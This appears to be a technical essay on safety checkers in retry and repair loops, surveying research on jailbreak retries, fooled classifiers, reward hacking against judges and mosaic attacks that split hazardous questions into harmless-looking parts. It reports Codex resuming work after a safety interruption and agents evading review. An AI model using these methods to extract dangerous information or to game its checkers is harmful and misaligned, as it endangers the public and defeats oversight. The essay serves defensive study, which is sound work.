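One attack randomly changes letters and capitals in the prompt. Within 1,000 attempts per request, it got harmful answers from GPT-4.1-mini to 92.6% of 159 requests. It did worse than another attack on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt per request can rank attacks in the wrong order. A simpler estimate based on 100 attempts predicted only 77.2%, partly because it gives requests that failed every time no chance of succeeding later.

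Software can resubmit requests without an attacker. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that OpenAI's command-line tool Codex automatically retried after a safety classifier interrupted its work. In 25 of 43 flagged trials, the work resumed and ran to completion. Refusals from Anthropic's models ended the trial every time. Retrying rescued legitimate work if the 25 flags were false alarms, but if they were correct, an ordinary reconnection let Codex finish work that a safeguard had stopped.

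### A filter that failed about three times in 100,000

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an early attempt to make such a loop extremely reliable. The task was to have a language model add one sentence to a short piece of fan fiction without injuring any character. A classifier scored each sentence for injury, and the system kept drawing new ones until one scored below about 0.2%. After 100 failed draws, it gave no output. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and block-and-retry works the same way.

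On ordinary stories, the first version of the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories because the model could easily write another sentence.

To work out the whole system's failure rate from the misses in the test set, Ziegler and colleagues weighted each story by one divided by its acceptance rate, which is the same division by a as in the retry formula. They estimated each acceptance rate from 100 new continuations. If the classifier rejects nine out of ten continuations of a violent story, the system draws about ten times for that story, but the test set may contain only one of those draws. Counting each draw equally would understate the risk if the classifier also did worse on violent stories.

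The researchers estimated 3.0 failures per 100,000 outputs for the first classifier. The retry formula gives about 2.8 using the classifier's overall figures, so repeated mistakes seem to have mattered little on ordinary stories. The evidence is thin because it rests on two misses, and the researchers warned that they had probably overlooked some rare failures with large weights.

They also trained classifiers on examples that people had written to fool earlier versions. The final version had an estimated 2.2 failures per 100,000, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

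People looking for failures could still find them despite the low average. Paid contractors, using a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's score, took an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. They could edit the continuation as well as the story, so they had more control than a user of a repair loop, who has to get the model to write the harmful text. But they found mistakes that random testing would rarely find.

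Many of these examples were borderline, but later in 2022 Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* described a much clearer failure. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher had a sentence in which a character explicitly dies, and the classifier gave it a score of 0.10%. Redwood said the training had not reduced random failures and its original announcement had been too positive. It suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks it had seen.

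Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found a similar gap between familiar and new failures in *Bounded Loops*, which tested checks for AI agents. Their checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work in a collection, but the team had already used that collection to repair the checks. When they froze the checks and introduced new kinds of damage, the miss rate was 23.3%. These were mostly checks on documents and code, so the figure does not carry over directly to safety classifiers. But if m were 23.3% in the first worked example, the risk would be 21% with one draft and 53% with four.

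### Smaller budgets and stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is a small retry budget. With B drafts, the average risk cannot exceed B times the average miss rate, even if the attacker raises h to 1. At a 2% miss rate, the limit is 8% for four drafts and 4% for two. The limit also holds when the checker repeats its mistakes, as long as the miss rate is averaged over the requests that actually arrive. If an attacker sends only requests that fall in the checker's blind spots, the miss rate is much higher and the limit offers little protection.

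The best limit on attempts also depends on how harmful a mistake is. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. In their theoretical model, when the harm was ten times the benefit, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every language model. Leaking dangerous information can easily do more than ten times as much harm as a helpful answer does good, which favours refusing immediately on the most dangerous subjects.

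A limit on attempts has to cover the whole attack. *OSGuard* allows three proposals at each state of the computer screen, so a task with twenty steps gets twenty separate limits. An attacker who resubmits a request also gets a new set of attempts, unless the system counts attempts across a user's related requests.

When no retries are left, the system should refuse. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a method that filters pieces of text while the model is writing and, if every candidate fails, uses the one with the best score. In the worked example, applying this rule to whole drafts would raise the overall risk from 6.1% to more than 66%. When the checker rejects all four drafts, there is a 98% chance that all four are harmful, so even a perfect ranking would rarely find a safe one.

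A developer can also make the threshold stricter each round. Suppose the miss rate halves each time, from 2% to 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, while the false alarm rate doubles from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%. With h = 0.9, the risk over four drafts falls from 6.1% to 3.1%, and the chance of a harmless answer falls from 32.0% to 28.3%. If the miss rate kept halving, the total risk would stay below 3.6% no matter how many rounds followed. Refusals would remain rare for ordinary users, rising from about one in 80,000 requests to one in 1,800.

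These error rates are invented, and a real checker may offer a worse trade-off. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) provides some evidence for the principle from robotics. It describes a system that replaces a robot's control program when a new version does better in tests. In simulations, checking the results repeatedly with an ordinary statistical test raised the rate of wrong replacements to 16.1%, three times the intended level. Requiring a margin 1.5 times as wide as usual reduced wrong replacements from between 0.005 and 0.021 per run to 0.001.

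A stricter threshold helps only if harmful drafts score close to it. In Redwood's work, a draft describing an explicit death scored 0.10%, below a threshold that was already as low as about 0.2%. A checker that gives a harmful draft such a low score may miss it at almost any usable threshold.

### A separate final checker

A separate checker can inspect the draft that the loop is about to deliver. If the checker rejects the draft, the user gets the fallback refusal and the loop does not restart. If the checker misses 20% of the harmful drafts that reach it, the risk with four drafts falls from 6.1% to about 1.2%.

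The 20% must be the miss rate on drafts that the first checker has already missed, which may be unusually hard to recognise. A final checker that misses 2% in general tests could do far worse on these drafts. If it shared most of the first checker's weaknesses and missed 80% of them, the risk would fall only to 4.9%. A different model trained on different data is more likely to catch them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring a second checker to agree cannot increase the number of wrong acceptances, however poor that checker is, because every draft must still pass the first one. The only errors the second checker can add are false alarms. The guarantee does not hold if a draft has to pass only one of the two checkers.

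The final checker must also run on every draft before delivery. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) describes an arrangement that uses less compute by running a second classifier only on conversations where the first has low confidence. A harmful draft that the first classifier accepts with high confidence never reaches the second.

Refusing when the final checker rejects a draft matters most when h is high. Suppose the final checker has a 5% false alarm rate and its rejections send the loop back for another draft. At h = 0.99 with no limit on drafts, the risk would be about 31%, because the loop would continue until a draft passed both checkers. If the loop instead refuses at the final checker's first rejection, the risk is about 14%. With a limit of four drafts, the two arrangements differ very little, so a low limit provides much of the same protection.

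The burden of a final checker would fall mostly on ordinary users. Retrying had almost eliminated refusals for them, but a final checker with a 5% false alarm rate would refuse about one in twenty of their requests. Making it less strict would reduce those refusals but let more harm through. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) cites work by Reizinger and Brendel, who argue that the false alarm rate determines whether a checker is usable in practice. It also cites an audit in which an AI judge caught only about 18% of the cases it should have. A final checker that weak would lower the risk only from 6.1% to about 5.0%, and every false alarm would still leave a user without an answer.

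## When the same checker guides the rewrite and approves it

When a checker explains its objections, the rewriter can revise the text to address them, so the loop in effect searches for text that the checker accepts. Most text that a good checker accepts is safe, so the search usually produces a safe draft, but it can also produce a harmful one that the checker mistakenly accepts.

Such a search could produce the hint about where Nora learned to row. Suppose the checker first flags the words "surprise party", and the rewriter drops them. The checker then flags the boathouse, so the rewriter replaces it with the place where Nora learned to row, and the checker accepts that. It never flagged Sam or Saturday, so both stay in. The loop removes the facts that the checker recognises and leaves the rest, even without an attacker.

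The retry formula assumed that every draft has the same chance of being harmful and the same chance of getting past the checker. Feedback changes both. As an invented example, suppose feedback cuts the share of harmful second drafts from 90% to 30%, but the checker's miss rate on harmful drafts rises from 2% to 20% because they now avoid everything it flagged. The chance that a second draft is harmful and passes then rises from 1.8% to 6%, although the chance that it is harmless and passes rises much more, from 9.5% to 66.5%. Feedback makes the second draft less risky only if it cuts the share of harmful drafts by a larger factor than it raises the miss rate. A test on ordinary harmful answers can't show whether this happens, because it doesn't measure the miss rate on repaired drafts.

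The effect is easiest to see where somebody measures the real goal separately. Wahi describes a loop in which one model rewrote the instructions for an AI contract reviewer and another model graded the reviewer's explanations. The grader was more likely to pass explanations that used certain technical terms. The first model added a standard preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no more precise at finding defects.

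### Choosing, revising and training

A checker's scores can shape the delivered text in several ways. The system can choose among several drafts, the rewriter can revise a draft in response to feedback, or the developer can train the rewriter on the scores. Some developers also let a model rewrite the rewriter's standing instructions, which works like training but leaves a readable record. Wahi compares several of these methods and distinguishes a single round of revision, which affects one answer, from changes that carry over to later requests.

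| Route | What changes | How far an error spreads | What a developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among drafts | Which draft the system delivers | One answer | The drafts and their scores |
| Revising in context | The draft itself | One answer | The feedback and every version |
| Rewriting the instructions | The rewriter's instructions | Every later answer | The text of the instructions |
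| Training | The rewriter's weights | Every later answer | Numbers that are hard to interpret |

Choosing is the easiest to analyse. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, each with its own probability, true quality and checker's score. The best output has a quality of 0.90, scores 0.80 and makes up 16% of drafts. The output with the highest score, 1.00, has a quality of only 0.10 and makes up 0.5% of drafts. If the system always delivers the highest-scoring draft, Wahi's numbers imply these averages:

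| Drafts compared | Checker's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight drafts, the system delivers the best output more often than not, but with 1,000 it almost always finds the rare output that fools the checker. The score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would keep adding drafts.

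A repair loop with a budget of three never compares anything like 1,000 drafts, and block-and-retry takes the first draft that passes instead of the one with the highest score. A small number of drafts also limits how far choosing can shift the system's behaviour. Statisticians measure such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Choosing the best of n drafts gives a divergence of at most

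ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 0.64 for four drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

A small shift can still do damage if the checker misjudges something the model already writes often. In another version of Wahi's example, the checker overrates an output that makes up half of all drafts. A method with a deliberately limited range, which stood in for small changes to the instructions, raised the checker's score from 0.75 to 0.87 while the true quality fell from 0.31 to about 0.04. Wahi therefore doesn't rank the routes by danger, because the risk depends on where the checker's errors lie and how easily the method can reach them.

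### Essays that improved mainly for their judge

In an early experiment on revising in context, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a single language model play both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author revised it. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays, under four conditions, first with GPT-3.5 and then with GPT-4. Three people with a background in the humanities scored each version by the same rubric, and nobody scored two versions from the same sequence.

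With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed and then levelled off, while the human scores lagged behind and fell in the last round. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a higher score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation.

Pan and colleagues also gave each version to a copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier drafts or feedback. The copy's scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model could judge the essays reasonably well, and taking part in the loop had inflated the original judge's scores.

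The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also depended on how much history each role had. The gap was clear when author and judge both had one earlier round, and it grew when both had three. It was no longer statistically significant when one role had more rounds than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that a model playing both roles with the same history misreads the rubric the same way in each, so the judge rewards changes by the author that make the text worse.

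GPT-4 did better. Its scores were still higher than the human scores, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Current models are far stronger than either, but the problem persists. *COBALT* (2026), a study of models that write code over several rounds, used incorrect test cases as feedback and found considerable reward hacking even in the latest models it tested.

PolicyMem avoids part of this problem because its assessor reads only the question and the current draft, much like the copy of the judge without history. But its assessor and rewriter both start from Qwen2.5 models, so they could share blind spots. A loop in which the checker reads its whole exchange with the rewriter would be closer to the essay experiment. The comparison is limited because that experiment tested writing quality and involved no attacker.

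A model trying to get past a reviewer might gain more from feedback than one trying only to improve an essay. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents told to evade review succeeded in 40.5% of cases with detailed feedback and 20.3% with a bare rejection. However, the detailed feedback came with a history of past attempts, so the design does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

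### Which of RAIL Guard's scores are independent

In a repair loop, the checker's own scores are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the evidence that feedback can distort most. In the RAIL Guard experiment on 426 failing answers, RAIL Guard's evaluator wrote the feedback, decided when each answer had passed and supplied the final scores. A separate judge, GPT-5.2, rated how useful the answers were and did not guide the repairs.

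| Method | Passed | Final score (0 to 10) | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Dedicated rewriting model with feedback | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |
| Original model with feedback | 60.3% | 6.71 | 4.78 |

For the method with the best pass rate, average usefulness, the only independent rating, fell 22.3% from the original answers' 4.70. This doesn't prove that the rewriter was gaming the evaluator, because actually removing risky advice could also make an answer less useful. GPT-5.2's ratings overlap with only one of RAIL Guard's eight qualities, how helpful and actionable an answer is. No outside judge scored safety or the other qualities, so the experiment can't show whether those improved or the answers only became a better fit to the evaluator.

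Self-repair, Verma and colleagues' term for giving feedback to the original model, preserved usefulness. However, their statistical test compares it with block-and-retry, not with the original answers, some of which GPT-5.2 had written itself. More answers passed with self-repair than with block-and-retry, but the average final score was almost the same, so gains on some answers were offset by lower scores on others.

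Of the 169 answers that self-repair left below the standard, 21 were worse than before. Verma and colleagues probably identified these 21 by RAIL Guard's own scores, in which case the count leaves out any answer that got worse in a way the evaluator could not detect. An answer can also pass overall after getting worse in one quality. Repair lowered the scores for accountability, which covers things like saying where a claim comes from, even though nearly all the answers from the dedicated rewriter passed overall.

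Another evaluator might well have passed different answers. RAIL Guard has a fast evaluation mode and a more thorough one. Across all the answers in the study, the two modes' scores correlated at only 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Verma and colleagues list their dependence on the evaluator as a limitation and recommend a study with human judges.

### Training the rewriter on the checker's scores

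A model trained against a checker can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a model trained to get high scores from a small judge model. It learned to write very long replies, repeat recent lines of the conversation word for word and put several alternative answers in brackets. Better filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger judge that was not used in training.

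A more detailed rubric does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a weaker judge agreed more with a stronger judge when it used rubrics the stronger judge had written. Models trained with the weaker judge still learned to exploit it, earning high scores from it while the stronger judge's scores revealed the reward hacking.

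PolicyMem uses its assessor at every stage. The untrained rewriter first writes several candidate repairs for each flagged answer, and the assessor scores its confidence that each one is safe. If the highest-scoring candidate clears a threshold, it becomes an example for the rewriter to imitate. The partly trained rewriter then writes new candidates. Bei and colleagues pair those the assessor rates clearly safe with those it rates clearly unsafe, and train the rewriter to prefer the safe ones.

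PolicyMem uses the same assessor for selection and training, for guiding each repair, and for final approval. If the assessor misjudges some kind of harmful text with high confidence, that text can become a training example. The assessor does make mistakes. The larger version of PolicyMem had F1 scores on unsafe answers ranging from 0.74 to 0.97 across five safety benchmarks. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

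The assessor's acceptance rate was 99.1% after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three. On its own, this is weak evidence of safety because the rewriter had learned to produce what the assessor accepts.

The better evidence comes from two judges, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, that had no role in the training or the loop. Each flagged answer got only one rewrite. The judges scored each rewrite from 1 to 4 on how fully it fixed the safety problem, how much legitimate information it kept and how well it served the legitimate part of the request. A rewrite counted as good if it scored at least 3 on every criterion that applied.

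| Rewriter | Safety | Information | Helpfulness | Good on all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, a larger untrained model | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with GPT-4o as teacher | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PolicyMem | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

The outside judges rated the trained rewriter's safety well above that of the same model without training, and also above that of the version that learned from GPT-4o. If the rewriter had mainly learned to exploit the assessor, these judges should have seen little improvement. Their ratings are therefore good evidence that training on the assessor's scores made the rewriter safer on ordinary flagged answers. The improvement also seems to carry over to somewhat different material, since the rewriter trained on data from only two of the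 five benchmarks.

The 99.1% and 76.8% figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not in itself evidence of gaming. The assessor judges only whether an answer is safe, while the outside judges also considered whether it kept legitimate information and offered enough help. Their safety ratings averaged 3.98 out of 4, so at most about one in 80 could have been below 3. Nearly all of the rewrites that fell short must therefore have lost too much legitimate information or offered too little help.

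Both outside judges are language models from the same company, so they could overlook the same hints. Their instructions are to score how far a rewrite resolves the original violation, and don't include working out what a particular reader could recover from it. A judge with no information about Nora's childhood could give full marks to a rewrite that hints at where she learned to row.

The tests also involved no adaptive attackers. One of the benchmarks contains adversarial prompts, but other researchers wrote them beforehand without targeting PolicyMem. An attacker who knew the system could look for requests whose repaired answers are still harmful in ways the assessor misses. The average for ordinary flagged answers doesn't measure how often that would work, just as Redwood's low failure rate on ordinary stories didn't measure how quickly people could fool its classifier.

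Developers can make shortcuts easier to spot by storing what the rewriter learns in written instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) set up three tasks with flawed scoring. In one, a model had to build a chain of words and criticise its own answer before an automated grader judged the whole response. The model could score higher by leaving out the criticism, which made the grader less likely to notice mistakes. A rewriter could similarly learn to write text that makes its checker less likely to notice problems.

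Biddulph and Carroll compared ordinary training with a method in which a second model rewrites the first one's instructions to raise its score. Rewriting the instructions generally increased cheating and lowered true performance. But among the versions that cheated often, the new instructions usually described the trick, and did so more consistently than the trained models' step-by-step reasoning. Cheating fell and true performance rose when another model, told which trick to look for, deleted those passages. A developer could read a rewriter's instructions the same way, though a harmless-looking instruction can still have unexpected effects.

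### Approval by a checker that did not guide the repair

Removing the feedback altogether would solve this, but most flawed drafts contain honest mistakes, and a rewriter that doesn't know what was wrong has to guess how to fix them. If the assistant mentions the boathouse because it didn't know the place was secret, one sentence of feedback fixes the problem, whereas a fresh attempt may well mention the boathouse again. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of judge models on open-ended tasks, revising answers with a judge's comments consistently improved them, and so did choosing the best of several answers.

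Detailed feedback may even lead to less overfitting than a bare score. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a system that rewrote an AI research assistant's instructions. The improvement carried over to new tasks when the system received separate feedback on each aspect of quality, but performance on new tasks got worse when it received only an overall score. A judge model from another company measured a larger gain from detailed feedback than the original judge had. An overall score doesn't show why one version did better than another, so a system that receives nothing else may be more likely to keep a change that raised the score by chance.

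The remedy is to keep the feedback but leave approval to a checker that neither guided nor trained the rewriter. *Autorubric* (2026) contains a small example of the difference this makes. A model trained on one judge's scores improved from 0.756 to 0.795 when scored by that judge, but only from 0.772 to 0.795 when scored by an independent judge, a gain about two-fifths smaller. The first judge gave perfect scores to 21 of 81 answers before training and 30 afterwards, while the independent judge gave them to 25 and then 26.

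*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) applies the same principle to a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The score used in training was bound to rise, so two judges from other model families rescored the answers without seeing the rubric. Both judges' scores showed a small, consistent gain of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

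To be independent, the approving checker should come from a different model family and should not read the earlier drafts or the feedback, since that shared history seems to have caused much of the trouble in the essay experiment. Its reasons should not go back to the rewriter. Developers should also avoid using its verdicts to choose between versions of the rewriter, because even a simple pass rate reveals information about the checker if they tune against it often enough. Wahi adds that several different judges can still share a weakness, such as a preference for long answers or familiar phrases.

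If the second checker rejects the rewrite, the system should return the fallback refusal, as with any final checker. Restarting the loop instead would make it search for text that both checkers accept, and the second checker would gradually lose its independence. An attacker can attempt a slower version of that search from outside by sending new requests and watching which answers come back.

When a rule can be written down exactly, a simple program can make the final decision. In Wahi's production system, mechanical checks reject certain changes regardless of the judge model's verdict, and the system then measures the effect of every change it applies. The judge had read the proposed changes but could not tell what they would do, and it approved six that made performance worse. One of them cut the pass rate on a set of tests from 88.9% to 33.3%.

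For Nora's assistant, a program could block any answer that names the boathouse or gives the time of the party. It would miss the hint about rowing, so the approving checker would also need the list of six facts and some information about what Nora already knows. It could then check for facts she could work out from the answer, which the checker guiding the rewrite may never have checked for.

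## Harmful content divided among partial repairs

If a checker evaluates one answer at a time, Nora can learn the whole secret by combining answers that each reveal little. She might collect several repaired versions of the same answer, each missing different facts. A developer can prevent that fairly easily. Nora might instead use a mosaic attack, asking a series of different questions that are each harmless and deserve an answer, but whose answers are harmful when combined. This is much harder to stop.

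### Several repairs of one answer

Suppose the rewriter always removes two of the six facts and picks them at random. One version leaves Nora with four facts. If she asks again and gets a second version, a particular fact stays hidden only if both versions omit it, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. After n versions, the number of facts she can expect to hold is

6 × (1 − (1/3)^n)

| Versions received | Facts Nora can expect to hold | Chance that she holds all six |
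|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 5.33 | 40% |
| 3 | 5.78 | 78% |

Each version has a residual payload of 4/6, so scoring the versions separately doesn't show the increase from combining them. The tests of PolicyMem, RAIL Guard and CareGuardAI all scored repaired answers separately, and it is still unknown how often combining answers increases the payload in a working loop. It seems likely to do so at least sometimes. In PolicyMem, for example, rewording a question could change which policies score highest against the draft, and the rewriter may then remove different facts.

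A real rewriter would remove the most obvious facts most often, so Nora would learn them more slowly. But even if each version independently has a 90% chance of leaving out the boathouse, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions mentions it.

Removing the same parts every time keeps Nora from learning more with each version. If every version omits the place and the host, she has four facts after one version and still has four after a hundred. The system therefore has to decide what to withhold before it looks at any draft, for instance by storing a list alongside the secret. The list has to cover hints as well as exact words. It should also be tied to the secret rather than to a user or conversation, so that it still applies if Nora opens a new account.

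A fixed list only prevents the leak from growing. The first answer still reveals the four facts that are not on the list, so the list for Nora should contain all six. A harmless detail listed by mistake also stays hidden, however often a user asks.

Developers can't write such a list for every dangerous subject a model learned about in training. They could store the first repaired answer and return it whenever a user asks the same question again, but this works only if the system recognises reworded versions of the question.

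### What a partial answer gives away

Repair makes this problem worse mainly because it replaces many refusals with partial answers. A refusal reveals none of the six facts, but with repair each question may reveal something.

Counting facts understates some of these gains, because a hint can make a fact much more likely without settling it. A finer measure comes from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, who compare the probability that an attacker assigns to the right answer before and after seeing the system's replies:

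leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

The measure is zero if the replies change nothing, so it excludes what the attacker already knew. The first factor lowers the score of an attacker who still knows little. For example, rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

Suppose Nora thinks the party is equally likely to be at any of ten places. One repaired answer implies that the place is by the river, which is true of three of them. Another implies that the building is old, which is true of four, and only the boathouse is both old and by the river.

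| What Nora has read | Probability she gives the boathouse | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0 |
| Only the hint about the river | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Only the hint about the old building | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Both hints | 1.00 | 2.30 |

The two answers together leak more than three times the sum of what they leak separately. A checker with a limit of 0.5 per answer would pass both.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. The same classifier filtered the target model's inputs and outputs. A small attacking model tried either to gather related information through harmless-looking questions or to get a direct answer with PAIR, an automated jailbreak. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, the harmless-looking questions leaked an average of 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.43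 for PAIR, and triggered the filter 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15. The gap on chemistry was smaller, and with Mistral it was not statistically significant.

Glukhov and colleagues suspect that the harmless-looking questions did better because every reply contributed something, whereas PAIR needed one reply that was both clear and acceptable to the filter. If so, a repair loop could help both kinds of attacker, since a direct question that the filter would have blocked might now get a partial answer. This is an inference, because the experiment's system blocked flagged text instead of repairing it.

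*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) relates the size of each leak to the number of questions an attacker must ask. An attacker who wants to be wrong with a probability of at most δ needs at least

log(1/δ) / I

questions, where I is the average amount of information that each answer discloses about the target. For a 1% chance of error, the numerator is about 6.6 bits. If each answer discloses 0.1 bits, the attacker needs at least 67 questions, and if each discloses 0.5 bits, at least 14. These are minimums, and a real attacker may need many more. In tests on seven language models, attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand.

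A developer could limit the total leakage. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks no more than ε on average, even to the attacker best placed to use it, then k answers leak no more than kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Their example of a defence returns the real answer with some fixed probability and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose an answer could leak up to 1 unit, the limit is 0.5 over ten answers, and the extra term is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.05 on average, so the system can return only one answer in twenty, even to harmless users. Other defences could withhold less, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence with such a limit must restrict what harmless users learn when they want the same information as an attacker.

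### Why a checker needs to know what came before

In a mosaic attack, each answer is acceptable on its own, so there may be nothing to repair. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a defender who sees only the current request can't always be both safe and useful.

Take the question "Is the old boathouse free on Saturday evening?" If Nora wants to hold a rowing club meeting there, she needs to know that somebody has booked it. If she has already worked out that Sam has hired a place for her party that evening, the same answer tells her where it is. The theorem applies to any request that meets three conditions:

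1. In some harmless conversation, the user needs an answer to this request. Any substantive answer is useful, and a refusal makes the whole conversation useless.
2. In some harmful conversation, the user sends the same request, and any substantive answer completes the harm. A refusal prevents it.
3. The request and its answer are harmless by themselves.

To prove this, let p be the probability that the defender gives a substantive answer to this request. The defender receives the same words in both conversations, so p is the same in both. An attacker can always reproduce the harmful conversation by sending the same messages in the same order, whatever the replies, and then succeeds with probability at least p. A defender that never fails must therefore have p = 0, which means it always refuses the harmless user and is useless to them. The argument needs only the first two conditions. The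 third makes the result a mosaic attack rather than an ordinary harmful request.

The proof also shows that if a defender lets this attack succeed at most 1% of the time, it can answer the harmless user at most 1% of the time.

The second condition is the one that might not hold for a repair loop. It requires every substantive answer to be enough to complete the harm, but some partial answers may not be. For example, the assistant could reply that the harbour office handles bookings and give its number. That helps the rowing club and reveals nothing about the party, although Nora could still ring the office. Where an answer like this exists, the theorem doesn't rule out a safe and useful loop. But the rewriter has to find an answer that is safe after every possible conversation, because it can't see which one took place. A partial answer that gives away even a little may supply the information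 Nora needs next.

Showing the checker the last few messages doesn't solve the problem in general. La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations that differ only in their first message, which in the harmful conversation contains the information that makes the final answer dangerous. If each conversation has eleven messages, a checker shown the last ten gets the same input for both, so the same proof applies, as it does for any fixed window shorter than the conversation. The window in the proof contains only the user's messages, because a defender that could reread its own answers could use them to pass information forward.

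### A running record

The remedy in *Reflections and Fragments* is a running record called a watchman. The system updates it at every turn from the previous record, the last answer and the new message. The record has to show whether answering now is safe. A point in the conversation counts as unsafe if a substantive answer there could complete some harm, even if the system refused everything afterwards. The system refuses at unsafe points and answers at all others.

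This policy never fails if the record is always right and refusing everything never causes harm. In any conversation, the last substantive answer came at a safe point and only refusals followed it, so by definition the harm is not complete. The policy is useful only if some answer suits every harmless conversation with the same record and current message, and if no harmless user needs an answer at an unsafe point. The second condition is hard to meet because a caterer who needs the day, the hour and the place may ask exactly what Nora would ask. The record contains the conversation but not the reason for it, so the system has to refuse them both unless it knows who is asking.

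An exact record may need a huge number of states. Suppose a harm requires m different fragments. The record has to distinguish every set of fragments seen so far, because for any two different sets, some continuation completes the harm from one but not the other. There are 2^m such sets, or 64 for the six party facts and more than a billion for thirty fragments. But La Malfa and colleagues point out that storing one of these states takes only m bits. Nora, for example, needs only a list of six boxes to tick.

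It can be harder to decide whether the fragments add up to something harmful. If the system must test combinations one at a time, and each result gives no information about the others, it may need 2^N tests for N stored items. But if adding information never makes a harmful collection harmless, one test of the whole collection is enough. Nora's secret works this way because she can't unlearn a fact. The checker can read the new draft together with everything the assistant has already told her, and estimate how many of the six facts she could now state.

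In a repair loop, the record should contain both the user's questions and what the delivered answers revealed, because the questions alone don't show what a repair removed. The record would also show repeated repairs of one answer, since the second version would add facts that the first left out. The approving checker can read this record without seeing the discarded drafts or the feedback on them.

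A real record will contain mistakes. If it marks an unsafe point as safe at a rate of at most δ, the chance of failure over N turns can be as high as N × δ. With a 1% error rate and 20 turns, that is 20%.

La Malfa and colleagues trained models to defend themselves by having them play against models trained to attack. When an untrained attacker pursued objectives held back from training, its success rate fell from 17.0% to 7.7% against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from 63.0% to 48.5% against Gemma 4 26B. Both rates were still far from the zero failures in the theorem. The training also increased refusals of harmless prompts on a separate test set, from 1.4% to 6.7% for the Qwen model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma.

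### How often divided requests succeed

The theorem shows that some mosaic attacks must get through a checker without memory, but not how often real attacks do. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using questions whose answers would give an attacker real help. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused and two weaker models nearly always got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

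In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model without effective safeguards, divided each biology question into harmless-looking questions, sent them to a strong model and used the replies to choose an answer. The table compares this with asking directly and with the best of four jailbreaks for each model. The figures are the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, including some lucky guesses.

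| Strong model | Direct question | Best of four jailbreaks | Divided question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Dividing the question made the biggest difference for GPT-5, which resisted both direct questions and jailbreaks well. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the smaller ones. A repair loop would try to replace the remaining refusals with partial answers, but the study did not test how this would affect the success rate.

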